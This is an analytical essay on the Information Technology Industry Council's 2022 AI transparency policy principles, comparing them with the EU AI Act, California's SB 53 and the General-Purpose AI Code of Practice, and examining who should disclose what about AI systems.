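# The Information Technology Industry Council's 2022 Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems

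## What the paper is and how it defines transparency

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association of technology companies based in Washington, D.C. In September 2022 it published *Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems*, an eight-page paper advising lawmakers on what companies should have to reveal about artificial intelligence. ITI supports telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and explaining decisions that may harm their rights. It also wants lawmakers to confine mandates to high-risk uses, apply them only once a system is in operation, protect source code, and hold the deployer (the organisation that puts a system to use) responsible for disclosure. Later references often call the document ITI's "Global" policy principles, but that word is not on the cover. It belongs to the title of an earlier ITI paper, the *Global AI Policy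 Recommendations* of 2021.

### ITI and its members

ITI began in Chicago in 1916 as an association of office-machine manufacturers and took its present name in 1994, according to Wikipedia's *Information Technology Industry Council*. Besides lobbying, it sponsors the International Committee for Information Technology Standards, so it has a stake in the standards it recommends to legislators.

The association represented 80 companies in June 2026, ITI senior vice president Mike Flynn wrote in testimony to the Senate banking committee (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). They range from chipmakers and cloud providers to "leading frontier AI labs", the companies that train the most capable models. Members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia (Curi, 2026, *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*), as well as Apple, Amazon and Intel (Technology Magazine, 2026, *Top 10*).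 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, left ITI in September 2026 over an issue unrelated to transparency. ITI was urging Congress to drop three bills on chip exports that Anthropic supported.

ITI spent between €600,000 and €699,999 lobbying EU institutions from December 2022 to November 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *ITI*, a page that republishes the EU's lobbying register. It declared 12 lobbyists there, equal to six full-time posts. On 6 October 2022, within weeks of the paper's release, ITI met two advisers to Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the European Commission, with the EU's draft AI Act on the agenda.

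ITI lobbies in Washington on artificial intelligence, among other subjects. Its quarterly *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed in July, covers 14 issue areas and names nine lobbyists, but none of the listed bills has AI transparency in its title. ITI has also retained Fierce Government Relations since February 2025, and the firm's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists AI among the issues. Among ITI's members, Adobe puts its yearly dues at $300,000. Accenture's *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* lists $250,000, of which the company attributes $43,750 to lobbying.

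### Why the paper appeared in 2022

ITI's 2021 recommendations had described trust in AI as a shared responsibility of developers, industry and policymakers, and had encouraged governments to promote "meaningfully explainable" systems. By 2022 lawmakers were considering much broader requirements. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states were still amending it. In the US Congress, the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have required large companies to assess the effects of their automated decision systems and report to the Federal Trade Commission. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, was drafting a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which it finished in January 2023.

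The paper came out during a busy few weeks for AI policy. On 29 September 2022 a House subcommittee held a hearing on trustworthy AI. The hearing's charter, the House Science Committee's *Trustworthy AI* (2022), lists explainability, transparency and NIST's work on its agenda. Five days later the White House released its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the National Law Review described as a non-binding set of guidelines. The trade press covered ITI's paper at the end of October in *ITI Publishes Policy Principles for AI Systems* (Curry, 2022). ITI addressed the subject again a year later at a Senate hearing on AI transparency, in *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer* (Strayer, 2023).

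ITI names only the AI Act among these proposals. But it insists that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI systems rather than "algorithms", which seems to be a response to the American bills.

### The nine recommendations

ITI advises policymakers to:

1. Decide what a transparency requirement is meant to achieve.
2. Decide whom it serves, when in a system's life it applies and who must comply.
3. Match requirements to the risk of the use.
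4. Define transparency clearly in the law or policy itself.
5. Treat explainability as one way among several of earning trust.
6. Give users enough information to understand decisions that may harm their fundamental rights, and a way to have those decisions reviewed or to challenge them.
7. Avoid making companies reveal sensitive intellectual property, source code or personal data.
8. Use voluntary international standards, so that different countries' rules work together.
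9. Make it easy for people to discover that they are interacting with an AI system, through disclosure rules that call for plain language, leave the details flexible and bind only the deployer.

### Transparency and its parts

ITI adapts its definition of "AI system" from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Such systems contain algorithms, but so does a lot of ordinary software. A law on "algorithmic transparency" could therefore apply well beyond AI, so ITI asks lawmakers to avoid the phrase.

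ITI uses **transparency** as an umbrella term for being clear about how an AI system "is built, operated, and functions". It lists explainability, interpretability and disclosure among the forms of transparency, and warns that people often use these terms interchangeably although they differ in meaning. The definition covers how a system is built, but none of the three forms deals directly with what data a company used, what tests it ran or what faults it found. Written records of these things are usually called documentation, which ITI does not define.

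**Explainability** is an AI system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. ITI takes this definition from ISO/IEC 22989, a voluntary standard that defines AI terms, published in 2022 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The standard is useful to legislators because engineers, buyers and regulators in different countries can use it to mean the same thing by the same word.

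Under the ISO definition, an explanation answers the question "why" without arguing that the system chose the best course. If a bank's system turns down a loan, the bank can explain the decision by telling the applicant that a short credit history and high existing debts counted most. It doesn't have to show that those were good grounds for refusal. But ITI's introduction describes accountability as including, where appropriate, "an explanation and justification" for a decision. A law based only on the ISO definition would require the bank to explain the refusal but not to justify it.

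ITI is inconsistent about how explainability differs from **interpretability**. It first says that explainability is about "why", but later says that explainability is "focused more on the how", while interpretability lets people understand a model's inputs and outputs and concerns the *cause* of the decision. A person who asks "why" normally wants to know the cause, so ITI assigns that question to explainability in one passage and to interpretability in another.

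The most likely reason is that ITI combined two vocabularies. NIST's January 2023 framework makes the same split, using "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why it did and what the decision means to the user. Both this scheme and ISO's are workable, but they assign "why" to different terms. ITI says it will use only "explainability", in the ISO sense, but returns to "interpretability" when it criticises the AI Act. The choice matters for the rejected loan applicant, because a description of how a model turns inputs into a score may not identify the facts that led to the rejection.

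**Disclosure** generally means making users aware that they are interacting with or using an AI system, usually in real time, for example through a notice at the top of a chat window. ITI's ninth recommendation says a disclosure should generally also include a high-level account of how the system works, its known limitations and how its makers expect people to use it. A disclosure for a regulator might add results on standard evaluation datasets, the frequency and weighting of different errors, and a comparison with human performance. The term therefore covers both a one-line notice and a technical file, and a legislator who used it in a bill on ITI's advice would have to specify which the law required.

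### Developers, deployers and users

ITI defines a **developer** as the entity that produces an AI system, and a **deployer** as the entity that decides the means and purpose of its use and puts it into operation. A deployer resembles a "controller" in EU data protection law, which determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. If a software company sells a program for ranking job applications and a supermarket chain uses it to hire staff, the software company is the developer and the supermarket chain is the deployer. A company that builds and runs its own chatbot is both developer and deployer.

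ITI notes that people sometimes use "producer" for developer and "provider" for deployer. This follows the ISO standard, in which a producer makes AI systems and a provider offers products or services that use them. The EU's AI Act instead uses "provider" for the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

The paper uses "user" even more loosely. A footnote defines the user as the person or entity ultimately interacting with or utilising the system. The ninth recommendation calls the deployer "the user that is deciding the means by and purpose for which" the system operates, but elsewhere it uses the word for a regulator reviewing the system. In the hiring example, the supermarket fits both the footnote's definition and the description of the deployer. The job applicant may fit neither, because a program can rank an application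 without the applicant ever using the program.

This weakens the sixth recommendation, ITI's most generous, which offers *users* an explanation and a chance to challenge decisions that harm their fundamental rights. ITI presumably means to include the applicant, since it compares the proposal to privacy laws that let people request review of automated decisions about them. Its diagram of the parties involved in AI, also modelled on ISO/IEC 22989, has a category that would fit, "AI subjects", separate from customers and users. But the recommendations do not use it, so a law that copied their wording could leave out the people with the most at stake.

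The same gap appears in ITI's chart of audiences and objectives, which is otherwise one of the more practical things in the paper. The chart pairs each group that might receive information with the purpose the information would serve:

| Audience | Objective |
|---|---|
| Users | Learn that they are interacting with AI; understand how decisions are made; obtain redress |
| Researchers and developers | Test and validate the system |
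| Regulators and third-party auditors | Evaluate the system's safety or other features |
| Integrators and providers | Investigate an incident |

"Providers" here are deployers again, and integrators are firms that build AI components into larger systems. ITI says the audience determines the content, form and amount of information. Someone contesting a refusal needs the few facts that decided the case. An auditor checking whether a system works equally well for men and women needs error rates across thousands of cases, which would be little help to the person refused. If a bill requires only "transparency", a company can't tell which of these to prepare.

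### The complaint about the draft AI Act

ITI offers the AI Act as an example of such vagueness. In footnote 7, it objects that the Commission interpreted transparency differently in Articles 13(1) and 52(1) without making clear how the two relate. ITI writes that Article 13(1) appears to concern interpretability and applies to deployers of high-risk systems, while Article 52(1) is closer to disclosure and applies to deployers of systems that interact with people. ITI acknowledges that amendments then under discussion might resolve the problem.

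The Commission's text of April 2021 partly supports the complaint. Under Article 13(1), a high-risk system had to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 52(1), people had to be informed that they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious from the context. These are different kinds of transparency, and the Commission's list of definitions did not include the word. But the relation between the articles was clearer than ITI suggests. Article 52(4) stated that the duties in Article 52 did not affect the requirements for high-risk systems, so a high-risk system that also interacted with people had to satisfy both articles. ITI also does not discuss the rest of Article 13, which required documentation, the kind of transparency for which ITI has no term. Systems had to come with instructions for use covering matters such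 as their intended purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks.

ITI is mistaken about who was bound by the transparency requirements in the draft EU AI Act. Article 16 made *providers* responsible for meeting the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, and Article 52(1) also named providers. Article 13 required providers to give deployers an intelligible system and a set of instructions. The draft called deployers "users"; the term "deployer" was introduced in the final Act of 2024. Deployers had their own disclosure duties under Article 52(2) and (3), which covered emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes.

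ITI probably made this mistake because of its own vocabulary, since anyone who takes "provider" to mean deployer will conclude that both articles bind deployers. The mistake hides a disagreement between ITI and the Commission. ITI wanted the duty to announce a chatbot to fall on the deployer alone, and it read the Commission as having already placed it there. The Commission had in fact placed the duty on the company that brings the system to market, which in many cases is the developer that ITI wanted to spare.

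## Which systems, when, and what information: the limits the paper proposes

ITI proposes limits on which systems a transparency rule covers, when it applies, what it can force a company to reveal, and how precisely it specifies what a disclosure must contain.

### High-risk uses, and AI rather than "algorithms"

The argument for covering only high-risk uses is based on cost. Companies use AI for everything from medical diagnosis to photo albums, and people need more information about some uses than others. Complying with a mandate costs money whatever the use, but where an error does little harm, the information has little value, so the mandate mostly adds expense and slows new products. Under ITI's definition, a bank's loan decisions would count as high-risk, but a music player's suggestions would not. ITI could have added that people who see notices on every product soon stop reading them,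 including the important ones.

But somebody has to decide which uses are high-risk, and the company selling a system has an interest in a low rating. The EU's AI Act lets a provider conclude that a system in a listed sensitive area is not high-risk, provided that it documents its assessment before the system goes on sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplified the Act but kept that duty. A law built on ITI's principle would need a similar duty, because a regulator can't check a company's decision that a system is not high-risk without information about that system.

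Some risks also come from a model's abilities, whatever people use it for. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, covers developers based on the computing power they use and places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. It is meant to prevent catastrophes, which an official analysis for the California State Assembly describes as harms causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A rule based only on uses would be hard to apply to such models, since a general-purpose model has no single use to classify.

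ITI says companies should disclose an AI system, whatever its level of risk, whenever it interacts directly with users or plays a significant role in a decision. Even a shop's chatbot that only gives opening hours would need a notice. The risk limit makes most sense for explanations, for which ITI calls high-risk applications "a more appropriate target".

Its preference for "AI systems" over "algorithms" is harder to defend. ITI argues that lawmakers should look at the context and purpose of use, but if use is what matters, a law shouldn't depend on the technique. An applicant refused a loan because of a points table that bank staff wrote by hand has as much reason to want an explanation as one turned down by a neural network. ITI is right that a statute on "algorithms" in general would be far too broad, but limiting the statute by use solves that problem. A law on automated credit decisions,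 for example, would treat both applicants alike and leave ordinary software alone.

ITI also warns lawmakers not to expect too much from explanations, and cites one study of how companies use them. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists at organisations that did not yet use explanation tools, and the others described how such tools worked in practice. Companies mostly gave explanations to their own engineers, who used them to find faults in a model. Specialists such as loan officers and content moderators were the next most common audience, and customers seldom saw any explanations. Interviewees said explanations could reflect accidental correlations in the data, that experts often had to check them, and that some methods were too slow to use in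 real time. Some explanations could also leak private data.

ITI reports this finding accurately, but the finding describes what one group of organisations did in 2019, many of them members of a single non-profit, the Partnership on AI. It doesn't show that customers can't benefit from explanations. Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations often had no clear idea of what they wanted an explanation for. A well-drafted legal duty could specify that purpose.

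Later experiments give mixed results. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to do tasks such as judging the tone of reviews with advice from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, which fits ITI's warning about "a misplaced sense of confidence". Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with AI help. Explanations reduced blind trust when they made a wrong answer much easier to spot. Both experiments concern people who, like a loan officer, take advice from a system. They provide little evidence about the applicant, who needs the reasons to correct a mistake or contest the result.

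### Only after deployment

ITI writes that pre-deployment requirements "will likely be difficult, if not impossible, to efficiently implement". It gives no reasons there, but its remarks elsewhere suggest some. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know in advance where others will use it, what data they will feed it or whom the results will affect. Nobody can explain a decision before the system makes it. Documents written before release may be out of date after the first update. On this view, a law requiring complete documentation before release would delay products for information that is partly guesswork.

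This argument is convincing for explanations of individual decisions but much weaker for test results, which a developer can have before release. ITI's chart of audiences includes regulators and auditors who evaluate a system's safety, and researchers and developers who test and validate it. Its diagram of an AI system's lifecycle places "verification and validation" before deployment, and according to the caption, transparency can exist at several points in that lifecycle. The performance data that ITI would give a regulator mostly come from this kind of testing. If regulators may ask for the data only after deployment, they can't use the data to keep a faulty product from reaching its first customers.

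The study that ITI cites also counts against this limit, because financial organisations were already doing some of what ITI calls difficult if not impossible. Engineers in the interviews used explanations mainly to audit models *before* deployment. Bhatt and colleagues found that, because of regulation, every model deployed in financial organisations already had to go through an internal audit, and that risk analysts at some lenders ran stress tests before loan officers could use a model.

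In its *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023), the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, made up of academic and industry experts, proposed evaluating systems before release to catch foreseeable dangers, and again afterwards because some harms appear only in real use. That answers ITI's point about missing context while keeping the check before release.

Two laws now require documents at or before release. One is the AI Act, whose Article 11 requires providers of high-risk systems to draw up technical documentation before a system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. Providers hold this documentation for the authorities and do not have to publish it. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated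 products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2030.

The postponement partly supports ITI's position. The European Union acknowledged that technical standards and national authorities were late and that the burden on companies was "heavier than expected". But legislators blamed the late standards and authorities, and they kept the requirement to document a system before selling it. As of December 2026, no company has had to comply with Article 11, so there is no evidence from Europe on whether the requirement works.

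California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A company that already publishes a system card, which describes a model and its tests, can include all of this there.

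So a pre-deployment requirement is possible, and it is probably not very difficult for these companies, which are few and rich and can use a document that many of them were already writing. The same duty would be harder for a small firm selling specialised hiring software, and SB 53 provides little evidence about that case. Other states have followed California. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has added yearly independent audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". Congress could still undo these laws. A draft House bill from June 2026 would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, but would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House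 Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

ITI's limit to deployed systems also rests on the assumption that the danger begins with deployment. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). These are allegations, but a law limited to deployed systems would not have required any information about such tests. SB 53 partly covers them by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

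### Source code and "sensitive IP"

ITI gives three reasons against requiring companies to disclose source code. Competitors could copy trade secrets that took years to develop. Criminals could study the code to manipulate the system, as a spammer might with a spam filter. And code "would not yield the information necessary" to understand a decision, so disclosure would create these risks with little benefit to the public.

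The last claim is largely right for members of the public. Bhatt and colleagues also say that published code would not give most users an explanation they could understand. A modern AI system's code mainly sets out how to train and run a model, while the model's behaviour depends heavily on its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. A refused applicant could therefore read all of the bank's code and still not know why they were refused.

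An auditor might learn more from source code than a user would, such as that a program drops incomplete applications or applies a different cut-off in some postcodes. ITI tells lawmakers to fit information to its audience, yet here it bases a rule for everyone on what a user could understand. It does allow for some access, asking that any request for code make clear why the access is necessary and who wants it. The final AI Act takes much the same approach. Under Article 74(13), authorities can obtain the source code of a high-risk system on a reasoned request if they need it to check compliance and if tests and documents have proved insufficient. The EU thus gave code strong protection while still requiring documentation before release, although ITI had presented a ban on pre-deployment duties as a way to protect code.

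ITI doesn't define "sensitive IP," which makes the term a bigger problem than source code. It surely covers model weights, since anyone who copies them has copied most of the product. It shouldn't cover test results, because ITI itself suggests giving some to regulators, and a company that could call a poor result confidential would have to disclose little.

The argument is now about training data. California requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data before making a system available, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. xAI, which develops the Grok models, challenged the requirement, arguing among other things that it exposes trade secrets. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to suspend the law and that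 California has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision.

SB 53 protects trade secrets without first settling what counts as one. A developer may black out trade secrets in its published documents, but must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secrets. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group suggested another method, giving approved auditors controlled access to a system through a secure interface. Neither method requires a company to publish its code or weights.

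ITI also says that forced disclosure would "contravene widely accepted best practices for digital trade". This refers to clauses such as Article 19.16 of the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA). The article bars governments from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software owned by someone from another member country. Regulators and courts may still obtain code for a specific investigation, inspection or proceeding if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. Like ITI's paper, the clause distinguishes a general condition of sale from a justified request in a particular case. But it covers only code and algorithms, so it doesn't support a broad reading of "sensitive IP".

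Knowledge Ecology International's *KEI response to NTIA request for comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023) calls the USMCA language "far too restrictive". The non-profit argues that lawmakers should be able to require open code in some areas, and that trade negotiators should not take that choice away. The exception for investigations partly answers this complaint, because a regulator who suspects discrimination can still get the code. But it does not help a legislature that wants to see the code of every foreign-owned benefits or voting system before officials start using it.

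In October 2023 the US government moved closer to the critics' view when the US Trade Representative withdrew support for source-code and data-flow proposals in e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that Congress needed room to debate how to regulate technology companies. The July 2024 text from those talks has no source-code clause. The USMCA clause stayed in force, so the protection still applied in North America, but "widely accepted" had become a doubtful description about a year after ITI used it.

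### Flexible content

ITI suggests that an ordinary notice cover how the system works in outline, its known limitations and its expected use, with performance data added for a regulator. It asks lawmakers not to make any such list compulsory, since different readers need different things, the useful details vary by product, and disclosing some details does harm. For example, a bank that explained exactly how it detects fraud would be helping fraudsters.

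A company that chooses what to disclose can leave out whatever embarrasses it. Readers also can't compare two products if one maker reports error rates for women and men separately and the other reports a single average. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group agreed with ITI that audiences differ, but still wanted common forms of documentation for this reason. ITI's position also conflicts with its own complaint that vague laws leave companies unsure how to comply. The conflict is smaller if ITI means that a law should fix the purpose and audience and leave the format open, but the paper opposes prescribing "specific information", not just the format.

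SB 53 compromises by fixing the headings of a transparency report without, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, setting particular standards for what developers write under them. Anyone can therefore find out whether a company assessed catastrophic risks, but may not be able to tell whether its tests were as demanding as a competitor's. For an ordinary notice, a short list of required information would work better than letting companies decide everything they disclose. ITI's own suggestions would be enough for that list, with an exception for details that help people cheat.

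### Notice, review and the refused loan

ITI concedes that people should receive a plain-language notice, and that they should have a right to request information about decisions that harmed their fundamental rights and to challenge those decisions "as appropriate". This is a substantial concession for a trade association. *CDT Comments to NTIA on AI Accountability*, from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that people need an explanation of the particular decision as well as the knowledge that AI was involved, and ITI agrees.

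Whether the loan applicant gets an explanation depends heavily on the wording. Suppose she fills in a paper form, a clerk enters it into the bank's system, the system gives a low score and a loan officer refuses the loan. ITI grants the right to an explanation to "users", which describes the clerk and the officer better than it describes her. She must also show that the decision affected her *fundamental rights*. She has no fundamental right to a loan, but she does have a right not to be discriminated against, and she may need the explanation to find out whether she was. The bank could also argue that its officer made the decision, or that the scoring factors are sensitive IP.

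Article 86 of the AI Act avoids most of these difficulties. It gives the right to any "affected person", whether or not she used the system. It covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so she can still claim an explanation when a loan officer is involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, but she need only *consider* it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit scoring is a listed high-risk use. If these conditions are met, the bank must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. ITI's proposal is more generous in one respect, because Article 86 provides no review of the decision itself.

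Her position in December 2026 is less secure than this suggests. Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026, along with the other provisions that the Digital Omnibus did not postpone, as the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as well as the provider's duty to give the bank instructions for interpreting the score. A bank could argue that until December 2027 there is no high-risk system for Article 86 to cover. Read literally, the exemption for older systems might protect it even after that.

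For now, an applicant rejected by an automated system would do better to rely on older laws. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that data protection law entitled her to a clear explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of telling a loan applicant that she would have got the loan with $5,000 more income. If the credit agency claimed trade secrets, it had to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which would decide what the woman could see.

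In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles "applicants" who are refused credit to the specific reasons for the refusal. That term would have suited ITI's sixth recommendation better than "users".

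## Who must disclose: the developer or the deployer

A right to an explanation is useful only if the company that owes the explanation has the information. ITI writes that "only the actual deployer" should be responsible for disclosure. It argues that a developer can't anticipate every use of its product, so the organisation that chooses the use should tell people about it. The argument is strongest for general-purpose AI, because the deployer knows or can find out the context, the input data and the people affected, while the model's developer can't.

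ITI leaves the developer one duty, to ensure that its terms of sale don't prohibit disclosure. This is useful because a confidentiality clause could otherwise stop a customer from telling the public what it knows, but a developer can comply without telling the customer anything.

### A hiring tool with three companies behind it

Take the supermarket chain that uses a program to rank job applications, and suppose that the program's vendor built it on another company's general-purpose model. The software trade association BSA, in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, calls a company in the vendor's position an "integrator". In BSA's account, model developers know how they built a model but generally not how others use it. Integrators know what they changed, and deployers know the facts of a particular use. Applied to the hiring tool, this gives roughly the following picture:

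| Information | Model developer | Vendor | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and tests of the general-purpose model | Knows | Knows what the developer tells it | Knows what the vendor passes on |
| Tests of the ranking program | Doesn't know | Knows, if it ran any | Knows what the vendor passes on |
| Which jobs, what cut-off score, whether staff check the ranking | Doesn't know | May know in part | Knows |
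| Who applied and who was rejected | Doesn't know | May know, if it hosts the program | Knows |

If neither supplier had to tell the supermarket anything, the supermarket could still say that it uses a program to rank applications, name the vendor, and explain what its staff do with the rankings. It could also count how many men and women the program ranked highly, but only after using it on real applicants. It couldn't say what data trained the model, whether anyone had tested the program for bias, or how often the program ranks good candidates near the bottom. ITI wants a disclosure to outline how the system works and cover its known limitations, and the supermarket could only guess at both. If the vendor advertised the program only as a shortlisting tool, the supermarket might not even know that it was using AI.

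ITI's point about unforeseeable uses doesn't apply to the vendor. The vendor designed the program to rank job applicants, so it knows how the program will be used and could test it for sex discrimination before selling it. But under ITI's definitions the vendor is a developer, so it owes no disclosure. ITI takes an argument that works for makers of general-purpose models and applies it to every developer.

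Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) starts from a similar principle, that duties should go to whoever can foresee and control a risk, but divides them between the developer and the deployer. The developer controls the training data and can foresee some general faults, such as a tendency to produce disinformation. The deployer controls who uses the system, for what tasks and with what human checks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, goes further on information sharing, arguing that regulators should require mechanisms that carry critical information along the supply chain.

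The supermarket is free to demand test results before it buys, as a defender of ITI could point out. A national chain might well get them, but a single shop has much less bargaining power, and the vendor may have just as little with the company whose model it uses.

### ITI's later position

ITI accepted much of this within eighteen months. In August 2023 it published a paper on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build on, and on the "value chain" of companies between a model and its users. It restated the paper's main points in a letter of 2 February 2024 to NIST, which had asked for advice on its tasks under a presidential order on AI. ITI (2024) wrote that developers are best placed to manage risks in the model itself because they control its training data selection and testing, and that deployers are best placed to assess a specific use "when equipped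 with certain information from developers".

The information ITI had in mind would fill most of the gaps in the supermarket's notice. It includes the training data, what the developer did about bias in that data, how it protected sensitive data, the system's limitations and intended uses, and how the developer evaluated the system's capabilities.

ITI's letter treats disclosure by developers to deployers as voluntary. ITI wrote that deployers "need to receive" information, but it didn't ask for a law requiring developers to supply it. It described the individual items as ones that "might be especially useful", and it was writing to an agency whose AI risk framework is itself voluntary. It noted that several of its members already used model cards, short documents on a model's uses and limits, but thought these might not be "necessary or prudent" in every case. It also warned that details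 about datasets could help attackers or compromise privacy. ITI recognised that deployers depend on developers, but its position wouldn't help a deployer whose supplier refused to answer. Later in 2024, ITI returned to the division of roles in an accountability framework.

The letter's position on public notices is narrower than the 2022 paper's. In the paper, ITI wanted companies to disclose any AI system that interacts directly with users. In the letter, it supported disclosure for generative AI where the content or interaction "may mislead the user", as with photorealistic images. An obviously artificial shopping assistant would need a notice under the paper's wording but perhaps not under the letter's.

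In the letter, ITI also wrongly dates the transparency paper to 2021, the year of its *Global AI Policy Recommendations*, instead of 2022.

### How the AI Act divides the duties

EU legislators did not adopt the deployer-only rule. Article 50 of the final AI Act, the successor to the draft's Article 52, places two transparency duties on providers and two on deployers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* explains that providers must design systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated or manipulated content. Deployers keep the draft's duties on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes, and must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has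 reviewed or edited.

The chatbot notice, the most basic disclosure in ITI's paper, is the provider's job. This makes sense for a finished product, because the provider can build in the notice once instead of relying on every customer to add it. If a software firm builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, the software firm is the provider and has to design the notice, so the model's developer has little to do. Deployers' duties mostly concern things a provider can't know, such as whether a customer will publish a realistic fake video.

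Article 50 does little for the job applicant, since she never interacts with the ranking program. She depends on the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems. Teichmann explains that under those rules, a firm that builds a general-purpose model into a hiring system is the provider of that system and must document it. The supermarket, as the deployer, has to follow the instructions, keep logs for at least six months and be open with the people affected. This part of the Act is consistent with ITI's view that the deployer should deal with the public, but it also requires the provider to document the product.

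Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer of a general-purpose model must document the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give this documentation to the authorities on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties, and it must publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models that meet certain conditions are exempt from the documentation duties but must still publish the summary. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models.

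The article largely answers ITI's point about missing context, because the developer has to document the model, which it knows better than anyone else. It doesn't have to describe the supermarket's hiring process or predict who will apply.

### The Code of Practice and its critics

Independent experts wrote a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help developers comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still prove in some other way that they comply with Article 53. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta did not sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

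The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) contains three measures. Signatories document each model when they put it on the market, update the record and keep old versions for ten years. They provide the relevant parts of this record to authorities and to "downstream providers", which are companies, such as the vendor, that build on the model. They also check the record's quality and protect it from unintended changes.

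A standard form lists the items and marks who may see each one. Authorities must request their items and state a legal basis and purpose. Downstream providers receive theirs without asking, and can request more if they need it to understand the model or obey the law. The developer must normally reply to these requests within 14 days.

The vendor of the hiring tool would learn from the form the model's intended uses, the broad types and origins of its training data, and how the developer processed that data. It would not learn how the developer selected the data or tried to address bias, because the form reserves those answers for authorities. The form also has no field for test results, although Article 53 makes them part of the documentation. The vendor could request such information, but it would have to know what to ask for and show that it was necessary. By default, the vendor would get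 less information than ITI suggested in 2024 that a deployer might need.

Civil society groups mainly objected that the public gets even less. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, pointed out in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* that signatories don't have to publish their documentation. This chapter only requires them to publish contact information for requesting it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) had made the same complaint about the third draft. The ODI also thought that open text boxes would invite sparse answers. The form recommends 200 words on measures against bias, and a company could write that much without giving any figures.

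Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that a group of members of the European Parliament also objected, accusing the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency. The group included Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act. Days before the code's release, a coalition of civil society groups and academics had asked for more public transparency, notably about how developers manage risks, according to MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025).

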